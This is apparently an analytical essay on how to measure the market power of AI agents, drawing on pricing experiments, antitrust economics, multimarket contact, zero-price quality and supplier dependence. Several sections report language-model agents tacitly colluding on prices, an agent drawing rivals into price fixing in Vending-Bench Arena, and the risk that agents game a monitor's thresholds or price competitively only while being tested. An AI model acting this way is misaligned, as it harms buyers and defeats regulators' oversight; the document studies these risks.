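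In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other undercut it and took the sales. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win some sales. Because all buyers go to the cheapest seller, an agent's market share in these markets can swing between 0% and 100% from one round to the next, even though both agents keep their prices above cost.

Bichler and colleagues also found that language-model agents could earn high profits by undercutting algorithms that were slow to learn. An agent can therefore earn profits above the competitive benchmark without colluding, by adapting faster than a rival.

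### Which differences weaken collusion?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested ten kinds of market and ran each one ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Most of the agents were copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two copies told to value future profits charged an average of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price for two sellers.

Telling one of the two agents to care only about the current round reduced the increase to 10%, and hiding the rival's past prices from one of them reduced it to 7%. Replacing one agent with a trial-and-error program reduced it to between 2% and 8%. But pairing the model with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version left the increase at 21%. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices.

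These percentages understate the remaining collusion because, with two sellers, even the monopoly price is only 31% above the competitive price. A 7% increase corresponds to a profit-gain index of about 0.36.

The results for larger markets have a more serious problem, because Keppo and colleagues measured every increase from $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The last four columns below use the competitive price for each market size as the benchmark, assuming that all sellers charge the same price.

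| Sellers | Price | Reported increase | Competitive price | Corrected increase | Monopoly price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | $1.93 | 0.91 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | $2.05 | 0.57 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | $2.10 | 0.36 |

With three sellers, the agents charged the full monopoly price. With five, Keppo and colleagues concluded that collusion had failed to emerge, because prices never settled and ended at $1.51, only 3% above $1.47. The corrected increase is 15%, which is probably still too low because $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in each market. Adding sellers weakened the agents' power over price, but less than the reported figures imply.

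### Telling agents not to collude

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested the simplest remedy, an instruction to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion. With two GPT-5.4 agents, the average profit-gain index fell from 0.202 to 0.000, and the average price fell from $1.55 to $1.47, the competitive price. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.202 figure runs from about 0.04 to 0.36, so it is unclear how much the agents colluded without the instruction.

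The same instruction also lowered the index for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, from 0.442 to 0.188, but the model's average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90. The sellers therefore earned less and the buyers paid more, yet a regulator who relied on the index would have counted this as a success.

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two patient GPT-5-mini agents without the instruction charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price, which gives an index of only about 0.14. With the instruction, they charged $1.04, far below the competitive price and barely above cost. The effect of an instruction seems to vary so much between models that someone has to measure it for each one.

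Reading the agents' reasoning would be a poor substitute for measuring profits. *Collusion Risks* altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity while it reasoned, which moved the profit-gain index from 0.013 to 0.781. A language model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion between 32% and 34% throughout. The paper also tried a panel of seven judge models, and none tracked the change.

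### Splitting the products

Sellers can also avoid competition by each taking a different product. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) measured this using a game from a 2024 study by Ryan Lin and co-authors. Two firms choose how much of two products to make. In one scenario, the first firm can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total output of that product.

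In Cournot competition, each firm would make about 47 units of the product it makes cheaply and 27 of the other. The HHI for each product would then be 0.54, with shares as fractions. The researchers score agents by how far they exceed this level:

HHI excess = (observed HHI − competitive HHI) / competitive HHI

The researchers measure specialisation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products divided by the mean. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one. The competitive value is 0.27, and they calculate the excess as they do for the HHI.

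If the two firms split the products completely, so that each sells only one, the HHI for each product is 1. The HHI excess is then 0.86 and the specialisation excess is 2.67, which are above the paper's thresholds for severe collusion (0.80 for the HHI excess and 1.50 for the specialisation excess). Each firm still has half of the two products' combined sales, so an analyst who treated the products as one market would find an HHI of 0.5 (5,000 on the 10,000-point scale) before and after the split.

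Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three sets of rules, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and pairs of these models. With no rules against collusion, the average HHI excess was 0.49, and half of the runs counted as severe. Banning collusion in the prompt made no reliable difference, and 44% of runs were still severe. When a separate program monitored the firms and could fine or suspend them, 5.6% of runs were severe.

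That drop is hard to interpret because the program used the HHI and specialisation to decide when to act. The agents had a reason to lower the same measures the researchers used to judge them, whether or not they competed harder. Their total profits also fell by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

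The scores can also indicate severe collusion when the firms have gained no power over price. Lin and co-authors' agents often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which gives a specialisation excess of about 2.2. Total output is then higher than under Cournot competition, so the price is $57.50 instead of $63.33. Each firm earns about $1,438 a round, slightly less than the $1,444 it would earn under Cournot competition and far below the $1,800 it could earn from a full monopoly over its cheaper product. The profit-gain index is therefore about −0.02. The firms have split the market, but the split is partly efficient, because each firm mostly makes the product it can make at lower cost, and buyers are better off than under Cournot competition.

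### Scoring agents by money

Vending-Bench scores agents by the final balance of a simulated vending-machine business and doesn't compare that balance with a competitive or monopoly benchmark. The agents order stock, negotiate with suppliers and set prices. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines in the same place and can email each other, but each is still scored on its own balance.

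In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had used this channel to draw its competitors into fixing prices. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) summarises the Arena's findings as "monopolistic exploitation and de-facto price cartels". An agent that raises its balance by fixing prices moves up the ranking just as it would by finding a cheaper supplier.

Suppose two agents each sell 5,000 cans a year at $2.00, and each can costs them $1.50. One negotiates its cost down to $1.00. The other persuades its rivals to join it in charging $2.50 and still sells 5,000 cans. Each agent's annual profit rises by $2,500. The Lerner index doesn't show which agent fixed prices, because it is 0.40 for that agent and 0.50 for the one that negotiated a lower cost. Telling them apart would require calculating what each agent would have earned in competition at its own costs.

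The balance may still be the better measure of power in Carlsmith's sense, since both agents can buy the same things with $2,500. But it can't show whether an agent has power over its customers, or whether competition would soon take the gain away.

Agents can also gain market power by outlasting their rivals. In Karten and colleagues' own simulation, five firms run by the same model spent a year selling an identical good with a unit cost of $1. Firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut each other until 87% of them went bankrupt, and a surviving monopolist then charged 3.42 times its cost. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and charged 1.94 times their cost. These figures come from only three runs per model, but they show how much the timing of a measurement matters, because the survivor's Lerner index would have been negative during the price war and about 0.71 after it.

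Market shares can rise for reasons unrelated to price. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who chose among AI models for factual questions and came to prefer those that had answered correctly. When Qwen3 joined six other models, it received 36% of the questions, and the HHI rose from 1,941 to 2,430 even though users had more models to choose from. These shares measure model use, so they describe the position of AI developers rather than of agents that trade.

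### Benchmarks outside the laboratory

The pricing experiments show that margins and profits can reveal joint conduct that market shares miss. Four sellers with 25% each may be competing or charging the monopoly price, and researchers can tell which in an experiment because they know the costs and the demand function. *Collusion Risks* points out that demand is unknown in real markets, so collusion there can't be measured in the same way. Even in a simulation, a wrong benchmark made a 15% increase look like 3%. Anyone can correct that error using the published demand function, but no such function is available for a real shop.

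Investigators can sometimes compare prices over time instead, which doesn't require knowing the competitive price. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and co-authors. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This kind of comparison requires a period before the software arrived and some confidence that nothing else changed. The software in that study was not a language-model agent.

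*Collusion Risks* proposes testing agents in simulated markets before firms may use them to set prices. To pass, an agent would have to price close to the competitive level against varied rivals, including copies of itself. A low profit-gain index would not suffice, because an agent can also score low by charging too much. The test could fail if an agent recognised it, priced competitively while it lasted, and raised prices once a firm deployed it.

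## Can power spread over many markets escape the measures?

Suppose a firm sells in 400 markets, each with sales of $1 billion a year. In every market it has a 5% share and 19 rivals of the same size, each of which sells in only one market. Each market has an HHI of 20 × 5² = 500, far below the US threshold of 1,800. The firm's revenue is 400 × $50 million, or $20 billion. A monopolist in one market of the same size would have revenue of only $1 billion, but the HHI there would be 10,000.

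The Lerner index also ranks the monopolist higher. If the elasticity of demand is 2, Cournot's model gives the monopolist an index of 0.5 and the larger firm an index of 0.025. But the larger firm earns its small margin on 20 times the sales, so both firms take in $500 million a year above marginal cost. The larger firm also decides how to spend $19.5 billion a year on staff, stock and other inputs, compared with the monopolist's $500 million. If power includes control of resources and influence over people, the larger firm has more of it.

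Pooling the 400 markets doesn't help. The firm would have 5% of the combined sales, which adds 25 points to the HHI. Its 7,600 rivals would have 0.0125% each and add about one point between them, for a total of about 26. If a different company monopolised each of the 400 markets, the pooled HHI would be 25. The pooled HHI is therefore almost the same for an economy made up entirely of monopolies as for one with 20 sellers in every market.

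### Is size itself a source of power?

Edwards (1955) argued in *Conglomerate Bigness as a Source of Power* that a conglomerate, a large firm with many lines of business, can be powerful without a monopoly in any of them. Its main advantage is that it can spend large sums wherever it chooses, so at any moment it can "outbid, outspend, or outlose" a smaller company.

Suppose the firm with 400 markets starts a price war over one rival's customers, and each side loses $10 million. That is 2% of what the firm takes in above marginal cost in a year. The rival takes in only $1.25 million a year above marginal cost, so its loss equals eight years of that income.

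A large firm can also threaten to make its own supplies. If packaging costs $1 million a year in each of the firm's 400 markets, the firm spends $400 million on it, which might be enough to use a factory's full capacity. To keep the firm as a customer, a supplier has to offer a price close to what the firm would pay to make the packaging itself. A rival that spends $1 million can't make the same threat. Yet if all the sellers in the 400 markets buy similar packaging, the firm accounts for only 5% of purchases.

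Edwards also described reciprocal buying, in which two large companies buy from each other on the understanding that the favour will be returned, and smaller suppliers lose the chance to sell to either. Outside the market, large companies can afford more lawsuits. A company with 500 patents can threaten a small competitor's customers with legal action even if many of the patents are invalid. Edwards admitted having no way to measure how common these practices were.

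### The Chicago reply

George Stocking, in a comment published with Edwards's paper, replied that nearly all of the market advantages were really either monopoly power or efficiency. For example, if a supplier already charges a competitive price, a large firm can't get a lower one by threatening to make the product itself unless it could do so more cheaply. But Stocking accepted that the advantages in lawsuits, politics and public relations were real and that the usual economic concepts didn't capture them well.

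The Chicago school, whose economists and lawyers judged antitrust rules by basic price theory, went further. In *Antitrust in Dubious Battle*, Bork (1970) argued that critics of conglomerates count the same power twice. In his example, someone owns the only cinema in a small town and can therefore rent $1,000 films for $800. The owner then buys a cinema in a city that has several other cinemas and demands a $200 discount there too, threatening to stop showing the distributor's films in the small town. The distributor refuses, because access to the small town is worth only $200, which the owner has already received.

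This is a good objection to the idea that reciprocal buying creates new power. But Bork conceded that the owner could give up the discount in the small town and take it in the city instead. An analyst who studied only the city would then see a buyer with many competitors getting unusually good terms, and the city's market shares would not explain why.

The Chicago school also doubted that price wars are profitable. As Posner (1979) summarised the argument in *The Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis*, a company that drives out a rival by selling below cost will attract new rivals as soon as it raises its price again. The example firm would also gain little from bankrupting a rival. If the rival's customers spread evenly over the 19 remaining sellers, the firm's share would rise from 5% to about 5.3%, and it would gain only about $135,000 a year. It would need more than 70 years to recover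 the $10 million.

Posner allowed one exception, for a victim with worse access to capital than its attacker, but he considered this unlikely. Edwards thought it was common, because banks favour large and diversified borrowers. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a firm in many markets can also gain from an unprofitable price war if it frightens off challengers elsewhere. The $10 million war would pay for itself within a year if, by discouraging price cuts, it brought in an extra $25,100 from each of the other 399 markets.

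Bork argued more broadly that concentration across the whole economy is irrelevant to competition in particular markets, and that Congress could pass a separate law if it considered such concentration harmful. This is an argument about the proper scope of antitrust law, so it doesn't settle whether size gives a firm other kinds of power. For measuring an AI agent's power, it also matters little whether cheaper packaging counts as bargaining strength or as efficiency, because the agent can spend the savings either way. The Chicago reply therefore doesn't refute the claim that a large firm has power because it can outspend others, do without suppliers and afford lawsuits. It does mostly answer the concern about reciprocal buying, since a firm with 5% of each market has little to trade.

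### Meeting the same rivals in many markets

Edwards also thought that large companies would avoid attacking each other. A company that cut prices in a large rival's best market could expect retaliation in many others, so both had reason to "live and let live".

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this reasoning holds. Suppose two firms split a market at the monopoly price. Let V be the present value of all the monopoly profits, and let δ be the value today of a dollar received one period later. Each firm gets V/2 if both keep their prices high. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole market for one period, which is worth (1 − δ)V, and then a price war wipes out all later profits. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if:

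V/2 ≥ (1 − δ)V, or δ ≥ 0.5

If the two firms meet in 400 identical markets and would respond to cheating in any one by retaliating in all of them, a firm that cheats will cheat everywhere at once. This multiplies both sides of the inequality by 400, so the condition is still δ ≥ 0.5 and meeting in many markets does not make collusion easier to sustain.

It matters when the markets differ. Suppose that in a second market, also worth V, the firms can change their prices only every other period. The same reasoning gives δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.707. If cheating in either market starts a price war in both, the condition becomes:

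V/2 + V/2 ≥ (1 − δ)V + (1 − δ²)V, or δ + δ² ≥ 1

This holds if δ is at least 0.618. At a δ of 0.65, the firms can keep prices high in both markets if they link them, but only in the first if they treat them separately. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) uses these thresholds and then considers firms that can't see each other's prices and may mistake a slump in demand for cheating. If each market has a one-in-four chance of a slump, the chance of price wars in both is 1 in 16 when the markets are separate, but 7 in 16 when a slump in either sets off price wars in both.

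Firms can also shift their market power from one market to another. Fernández and Marín explain in *Market Power and Multimarket Contact* (1998) that firms may lower prices where collusion is easy so that they can raise them where it is hard. The lower prices make cheating in the easy market less tempting, and the threat of losing that market's profits helps hold prices up in the other. Prices can therefore be lower than expected from the HHI in a concentrated market and higher than expected in a less concentrated one.

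Meeting the same rivals in several identical markets can also help firms collude if each firm values an extra dollar of profit less the more it already earns, because it then has more to fear from losing its profits in every market at once. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, found that such contact always makes collusion easier for these firms. Nobody knows whether AI agents value profits this way.

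In the original example, the firm faces different rivals in each market, so there is no such contact. If the same 19 rivals sold in all 400 markets, the HHI of each market would still be 500, but the pooled HHI would rise from 26 to 500. The pooled HHI would then reflect a difference that the separate figures do not show, though it would still be low.

A merger can also create multi-market contact without changing the HHI. *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2020) describes firms A and B competing in one industry and B and C in another. If A buys C, A and B compete in both industries, but neither industry's HHI changes.

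### What tests of multimarket contact have found

Most studies have found that contact between firms across markets weakens competition, according to Eizenberg and colleagues' review. Fernández and Marín examined the prices of 2,221 Spanish hotels and boarding houses in 83 local markets in 1996. As the theory predicts, more contact went with higher prices where local concentration was low and with lower prices where it was high. Accounting for contact raised the estimated effect of concentration on prices from 0.14 to 0.22, although neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. Studies that ignore contact may therefore underestimate how much concentration matters.

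*Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Ciliberto and Williams, 2010) found that US airlines that competed with each other on few routes did not cooperate on fares, while those that competed on many coordinated almost perfectly. A later version added that competing on more routes matters only when the airlines have little or moderate contact to begin with. One aggressive competitor may prevent this coordination. Kim, Kim and Tan found signs of tacit collusion on routes without Southwest Airlines, but not on those it served.

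Eizenberg and colleagues' own estimate, for packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, was much smaller. The same two companies lead both markets. Contact across the two markets could have raised prices and profits by less than one percentage point, partly because smaller competitors limited what the leaders could do. The estimate compares the least competitive outcomes the companies could sustain with and without this contact, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement of what they did.

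These results concern companies run by people. Pricing agents could watch thousands of products at once and retaliate in any of them, which would make the threat of retaliation more credible. But Lee's Gemini agents, which met their rivals in only one market, seldom punished rivals who undercut them. Experimenters would need to test agents in several markets before assuming that meeting rivals in many markets restrains them.

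Firms can also sustain collusion by staying out of each other's markets, as *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) showed. Some agents in experiments divided up two products in a similar way. The HHI of a single market detects such a division well, because each firm has a territory to itself.

### When the products are linked

The example firm's 400 products are unrelated. In *Ecosystems, Antitrust Errors & the Numerator Bias*, Stucke and Ezrachi (2025) argue that the usual approach works even less well for companies such as Apple and Google, whose products are designed to work together. They trace Apple's power over app developers to its whole range of devices and services, which customers find hard to leave. US courts usually require a plaintiff to define a relevant market first, and the standard tests tend to produce narrow markets.

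Suppose a company sells five online services for $20 each. Rivals sell equally good ones for $18, but a customer who switches only one service loses $5 worth of convenience because the rival's service doesn't work with the other four. Nobody switches one service at a time, even though the company may have only 5% of each market. Market shares wouldn't show this advantage. The Lerner index would reflect it better, because the company earns $2 more on each sale than its rivals if their costs are the same. But if a rival offered all five services together for $90, customers could switch everything at once, and the company's advantage would disappear.

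Hovenkamp argues in *Digital Cluster Markets* that selling unrelated products together adds market power only if many customers want the whole group or supplying it together is cheaper. Rivals must also find it hard to assemble a similar group. Hovenkamp points out that people don't buy a toaster from Amazon because it also sells chainsaws, although Amazon may save money by using the same warehouses for both. Amazon has a small share of sales in most of its products, even though its total US retail sales were second only to Walmart's.

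Stucke and Ezrachi share some of this caution and warn of a "numerator bias", the mistake of inferring a monopoly from the size of a company's ecosystem without checking whether competitors could challenge it. The example firm's $20 billion would be such a numerator, since we can't infer from it alone that the firm could raise any price.

Jamison (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcers Overstate Market Power, Understate Market Value*, argues that looking at one product at a time makes companies seem more powerful than they are, because it leaves out the benefits they create elsewhere. Jamison and a co-author estimated that the iPhone's introduction caused more than half of the growth in mobile broadband in the 56 countries they studied. But a company can create a great deal of value and still have power over its customers. Jamison's example of BlackBerry and Nokia, which led the smartphone market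 in 2007 and lost that lead within a decade, is more directly relevant to power. Linked products make it hard for customers to leave a company, but they may not protect it from a competitor that replaces the whole system.

### Measures for the whole economy

The most direct way to detect a firm like the one in the example is to rank companies by their total sales, assets or profits. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), by Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, does this with a century of US tax data. The largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% by the 2010s. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and industries where concentration rose more also grew faster. The researchers took this as a sign of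 growing economies of scale.

These figures describe groups of companies. The United States has millions of corporations, so even the largest 0.1% includes thousands. The firm with $20 billion in sales and the monopolist with $1 billion would probably both belong to that group, and the measure would not distinguish between them. Berry raised a different objection in *Corporate Bigness and Diversification in Manufacturing*, arguing that the effects of a rising share for the largest companies depend on what happens to market power in individual industries.

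Economists often measure diversification with an index that works like the HHI in reverse. If pᵢ is the fraction of a firm's sales that comes from its line of business i, then:

diversification index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The index measures how widely a firm spreads its sales, not how large they are. It is 0 for a firm with one line of business and 1 − 400 × (1/400)², or 0.9975, for the example firm. A corner shop that earned $1 a day from each of 400 products would also score 0.9975 if each product counted as a separate line.

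| Measure | Firm with 5% of 400 markets | Monopolist of one market |
|---|---|---|
| HHI of each market it sells in | 500 | 10,000 |
| Lerner index (elasticity of 2) | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Income above marginal cost | $500 million | $500 million |
| Sales | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of total sales in 400 such markets | 5% | 0.25% |
| Diversification index | 0.9975 | 0 |

Of these measures, total sales come closest to the resources a firm directs, but they overstate the power of a wholesaler that pays nearly all its revenue to suppliers. Assets would understate the power of an AI agent that rented its computers and warehouses. In this example, profits would rank the firm and the monopolist equally if neither had fixed costs, and they would not reflect the power of an agent that reinvested everything it earned.

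### An agent that can enter anywhere

Few companies resemble the example firm, partly because each new line of business needs managers who understand it. Edwards listed bureaucratic inefficiency among the forces that might keep large companies from growing further. An AI agent that can easily copy itself may face much less of this inefficiency.

Suppose a small market would bring in $50,000 a year above marginal cost. A company that had to pay a manager $100,000 would stay out. An agent that needed only $5,000 of extra compute would enter and keep $45,000. If it found 10,000 such markets, it would earn $450 million a year without having a large share of any market big enough to be worth investigating.

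Each time the agent took 5% of a market from 19 equal sellers, the HHI would drop from 526 to 500. If it did this 400 times, competition authorities would see 400 markets become slightly more competitive, and buyers would probably benefit in each of them. Meanwhile, the agent's sales would have grown from nothing to $20 billion.

No AI agent is close to having power spread over many markets yet. Opening a business has become cheap for agents, but winning even 5% of a market still seems hard, since most of the businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench* found no customers.

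If agents get better at this, measuring their power will require adding up everything each agent controls across markets. Company rankings would capture that total only if the agent worked for a single company. Hadfield and Koh's idea of registering agents could help with agents that work for more than one company, but only if the register recorded which agent ran each business.

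## What about power that does not show in prices?

Adding up an AI agent's sales across every market would still miss anything it does for free. Suppose an agent runs a free assistant that makes money by showing users advertisements. The Lerner index is undefined on the users' side because it divides by the price, which is zero. If the agent doubles the number of advertisements and nobody leaves, its share of users and the HHI stay the same, even though every user gets a worse service.

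The OECD's *Quality considerations in digital zero-price markets* (2018) suggests that the ability to worsen quality unilaterally is an equivalent of market power for free products. For digital services, quality includes privacy, data security, the amount of advertising and how easily users can leave.

### A small fall in quality instead of a small rise in price

The hypothetical monopolist test can't define the market for a free product, because a 5% increase in a price of zero is still zero. Investigators can instead ask whether a company that controlled all the free assistants would profit from making them slightly worse. Lawyers call this the SSNDQ test, short for "small but significant non-transitory decrease in quality".

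Suppose extra advertisements would raise the company's revenue from $10 to $10.50 per user. If serving a user costs almost nothing, the change is profitable as long as fewer than 4.8% of users leave.

Privacy is much harder to fit into this calculation. If the assistants started keeping conversations for a year instead of a month, nobody could say whether quality had fallen by 5% or 50%. The 2018 OECD note suggests looking at how many kinds of data a company collects, how often, whether it keeps collecting them while people use other services, and who else receives them. But there is no agreed way to weigh these factors against each other. Some users might even count the longer storage as an improvement, because the assistant would remember more about them.

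Other kinds of quality are easier to measure. Almost everyone prefers better data security, although people differ in how much they would give up for it. Investigators can count minutes of advertising, but this treats a useful advertisement the same as an irritating one. If a company also sells a version without advertisements, its price gives some idea of how much users value avoiding them. Researchers can measure an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. If accuracy falls and few users leave, however, they may have no good alternative, or they may not have noticed the change.

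Authorities rarely use the SSNDQ test. In 2013 the OECD reported that few authorities had managed to assess quality systematically, and in a 2018 note it described the test as often mentioned but seldom applied. The EU's 2024 notice on market definition treats the test as a conceptual framework, according to HSF Kramer's *A new EU market definition notice fit for new market realities* (2024).

The test played a part in one of the EU's largest competition cases, though the case concerned Google's power rather than an AI agent's. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google for abusing its dominance in markets connected with the Android operating system. Android ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices, according to the Commission's figures in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), from the EU's highest court. Google publishes Android's source code for anyone to use, so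 the Commission asked what would happen if Android's quality fell slightly. It concluded that Apple's iOS did not constrain Android enough, partly because users were loyal to their operating system and switching was costly.

The EU's General Court accepted this analysis in 2022, ruling that the Commission could apply the test without first setting a precise quantitative standard for the fall in quality (Wolters Kluwer's *Google Android*). The court reduced the fine slightly, to €4.125 billion, and the CJEU upheld its ruling in July 2026 (Clifford Chance's *Google Android*, 2026).

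The ruling makes the test easier to use in court but less useful for measuring power. Without a scale for quality, the test can help show that a company faces too little competition, but not how much worse the company could make its product. The test therefore couldn't rank two AI agents by their power over users.

In 2014, James Ratliff and Daniel Rubinfeld questioned whether a dominant company would want to make a free product worse, because it would lose users and advertising revenue. According to the OECD note, this argument assumes that users have alternatives and notice the change. A company may also profit directly from lower quality, for example by ranking paying advertisers above more relevant search results.

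### Choosing who gets the business

The search engine in this example also decides which businesses its users find. Buyers often rely on someone else's choice. The European Commission's 2024 notice gives the example of prescription medicines, which doctors choose, patients take and insurers largely pay for. An AI agent that picks suppliers for its users is in a similar position to the doctor. It sells none of the goods, so its market share is zero, but a supplier it never picks may go out of business.

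*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents made this kind of choice. Each day for 30 days, each of 50 agents had one load to send and up to 20 trucking companies to choose from. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent had a priority, such as low cost or reliability, and saw each company's price, customer rating, size and specialty. The agent ranked three companies, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with enough room. Companies raised their prices when they received more loads than they could carry.

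In the main version, GPT agents saw all 20 companies, and the three most popular received an average of 79% of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month, their share had settled at 42%, compared with 18% when the agents chose at random. (This measure gives less weight to older choices.) The favourites had filled up and become expensive, which pushed agents towards companies with few or no ratings. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of weight and distance.

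The HHI of the first day's choices was about 3,100. It would have been 500 if all 20 companies had received equal numbers of loads. A competition authority that saw the higher figure would investigate the trucking companies, but they had done nothing to cause the concentration. The agents did not appear in the index because they had no sales.

The HHI is also a poor indirect measure of the agents' influence. The agents made every choice on both the first day and the last, although the top three companies' share nearly halved over that time. Agents choosing at random had the same control over who got the loads, yet they spread the business widely.

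Concentration doesn't show that the agents imposed their own preferences either. In one simulated market, the first-day favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable established companies, so human managers might have chosen it too. Ezaki and colleagues did not compare the agents with people. They describe the first-day result as an upper bound because the 50 agents' prompts differed only in their priorities, whereas real companies would set up their agents differently.

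A better way to measure a model's influence would be to replace it and see how much business moves. When the trucking companies stayed the same, agents on each of the three models had the same favourite on the first day, so swapping models would have changed little for that company. The models differed more by the end of the month. The top three companies' share was 51% with Gemini when all 20 companies were listed, while with Claude it stayed between 25% and 31% however many companies the agents saw.

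The platform that showed the agents their options also had influence. With GPT agents, the top three companies' final share was between 26% and 31% when each agent saw ten companies or fewer, but 43% when it saw all 20. Much of this rise was mechanical, because an agent can't give a load to a favourite that isn't on its list. Telling agents how much room each company had left reduced the top three's share to 29%. Using a mixture of the three models had no clear effect.

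An agent's bargaining power over a supplier can be roughly estimated from how much the supplier would lose without it. In the simulation, a company's costs were 60% of its initial price, leaving a 40% margin. A real trucking company with the same margin that got $1 million of business a year through one agent would lose $400,000 a year if the agent stopped picking it and no other customers filled its trucks. It would pay up to that amount each year to stay on the agent's list. If the agent charged for this, the payment would appear as revenue. If it asked for a favour instead, such as exclusive access to the company's data, the favour might not appear in the accounts at all.

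AI agents could also change who benefits from network effects, which make a service more useful as more people use it. On a large freight platform, customers attract trucking companies, which in turn attract more customers. An agent that searches five platforms at once weakens this advantage because its user no longer needs to be on the largest one. The OECD's *The Evolving Concept of Market Power in the Digital Economy* (2022) describes using several services in this way as important for keeping markets open to new entrants. But if most customers use the same agent, the trucking companies come to depend on it instead of the platform. The platforms' market shares would become more equal while the agent gained power over all of them.

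### Why refusing to sell can matter more than raising the price

A supplier can also have power because others can't do without its product, even if they spend very little on it. Suppose making a chip costs C and uses a quantity x of a metal with price p. The metal's share of the chip's cost is:

θ = px / C

If the metal's price rises by a small amount Δp, the cost of the chip rises by xΔp. The chipmaker may also switch to a slightly different mix of inputs, but for a small price change this saves almost nothing, because it was already using the cheapest mix. Dividing by C gives:

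ΔC / C = xΔp / C = θ × (Δp / p)

The percentage increase in the chip's cost is therefore the percentage increase in the metal's price multiplied by θ, the metal's share of the cost. It follows, as Akimitsu says of gallium, that losing the supply matters more than paying a higher price. If a chip costs $1,000 to make and contains 50 cents' worth of the metal, θ is 0.0005, and doubling the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.05%. Without the metal, the chipmaker can't make the chip at all.

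The seller may still have considerable power to raise its price. Alfred Marshall pointed out in 1890 that demand for an input tends to be less sensitive to price when the input is a small part of the total cost. If the metal's price rose tenfold to $5, the chip would cost 0.45% more to make. Suppose the chipmaker passes the full increase on to buyers, whose demand has an elasticity of 2. Chip sales would then fall by about 0.9%, and the metal seller's revenue would rise almost tenfold. If the seller's marginal cost were 40 cents, its Lerner index would rise from 0.2 to 0.92.

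The higher price would make the seller much richer but barely hurt the chipmaker. A seller that wants money should therefore raise its price, while one that wants to force the chipmaker to do something should threaten to stop selling. The Lerner index would show the first strategy only after the price rose, and would not show the second if the threat worked and sales continued at the old price.

A state holds this power over gallium. The Chinese government introduced export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply, according to Akimitsu.

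The HHI for gallium production rose slightly, from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025, because the last producers in some other countries stopped. The index would have been just as high if China had kept exporting freely. Shares of US purchases would be even more misleading, because a fully effective export ban would reduce China's share to zero just when China was using its power. The sellers with high markups would be those outside China that still had gallium.

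China's 99% share also overstates how long other countries would have to depend on it. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the material used to make aluminium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current production if plants installed the equipment to recover it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A buyer's loss from a ban therefore depends on the size of its stocks and how quickly other countries can resume production, neither of which affects the HHI.

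### Measuring dependence

These examples suggest measuring what would happen if a supplier stopped. Suppose an AI agent handles ordering for 100 of a region's 1,000 pharmacies and charges each $1,000 a month. If it stopped, 80 could switch to another agent within a day, at a total cost of $2,000 each. The other 20 have no alternative that works with their systems, so they would need 30 days to replace the agent and would lose $5,000 a day each until then.

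| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Market share | 10% |
| Monthly revenue | $100,000 |
| Share of its users with no quick alternative | 20% |
| Time those users need to switch | 30 days |
| Total loss if the agent stopped | $3.16 million |

The 20 pharmacies with no quick alternative account for 95% of the loss. If they could switch in three days instead of 30, the total would fall to $460,000, even though the agent's market share and revenue would be the same. Stopping for a month would cost the agent only $100,000 in revenue, or about $1 for every $32 of damage it caused, which makes a threat to stop more believable.

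The total loss is probably the best single measure of this kind of power because it accounts for both the number of dependent users and the time they need to switch. But it doesn't show whether the power belongs to the agent or to the owner or developer who can shut it down.

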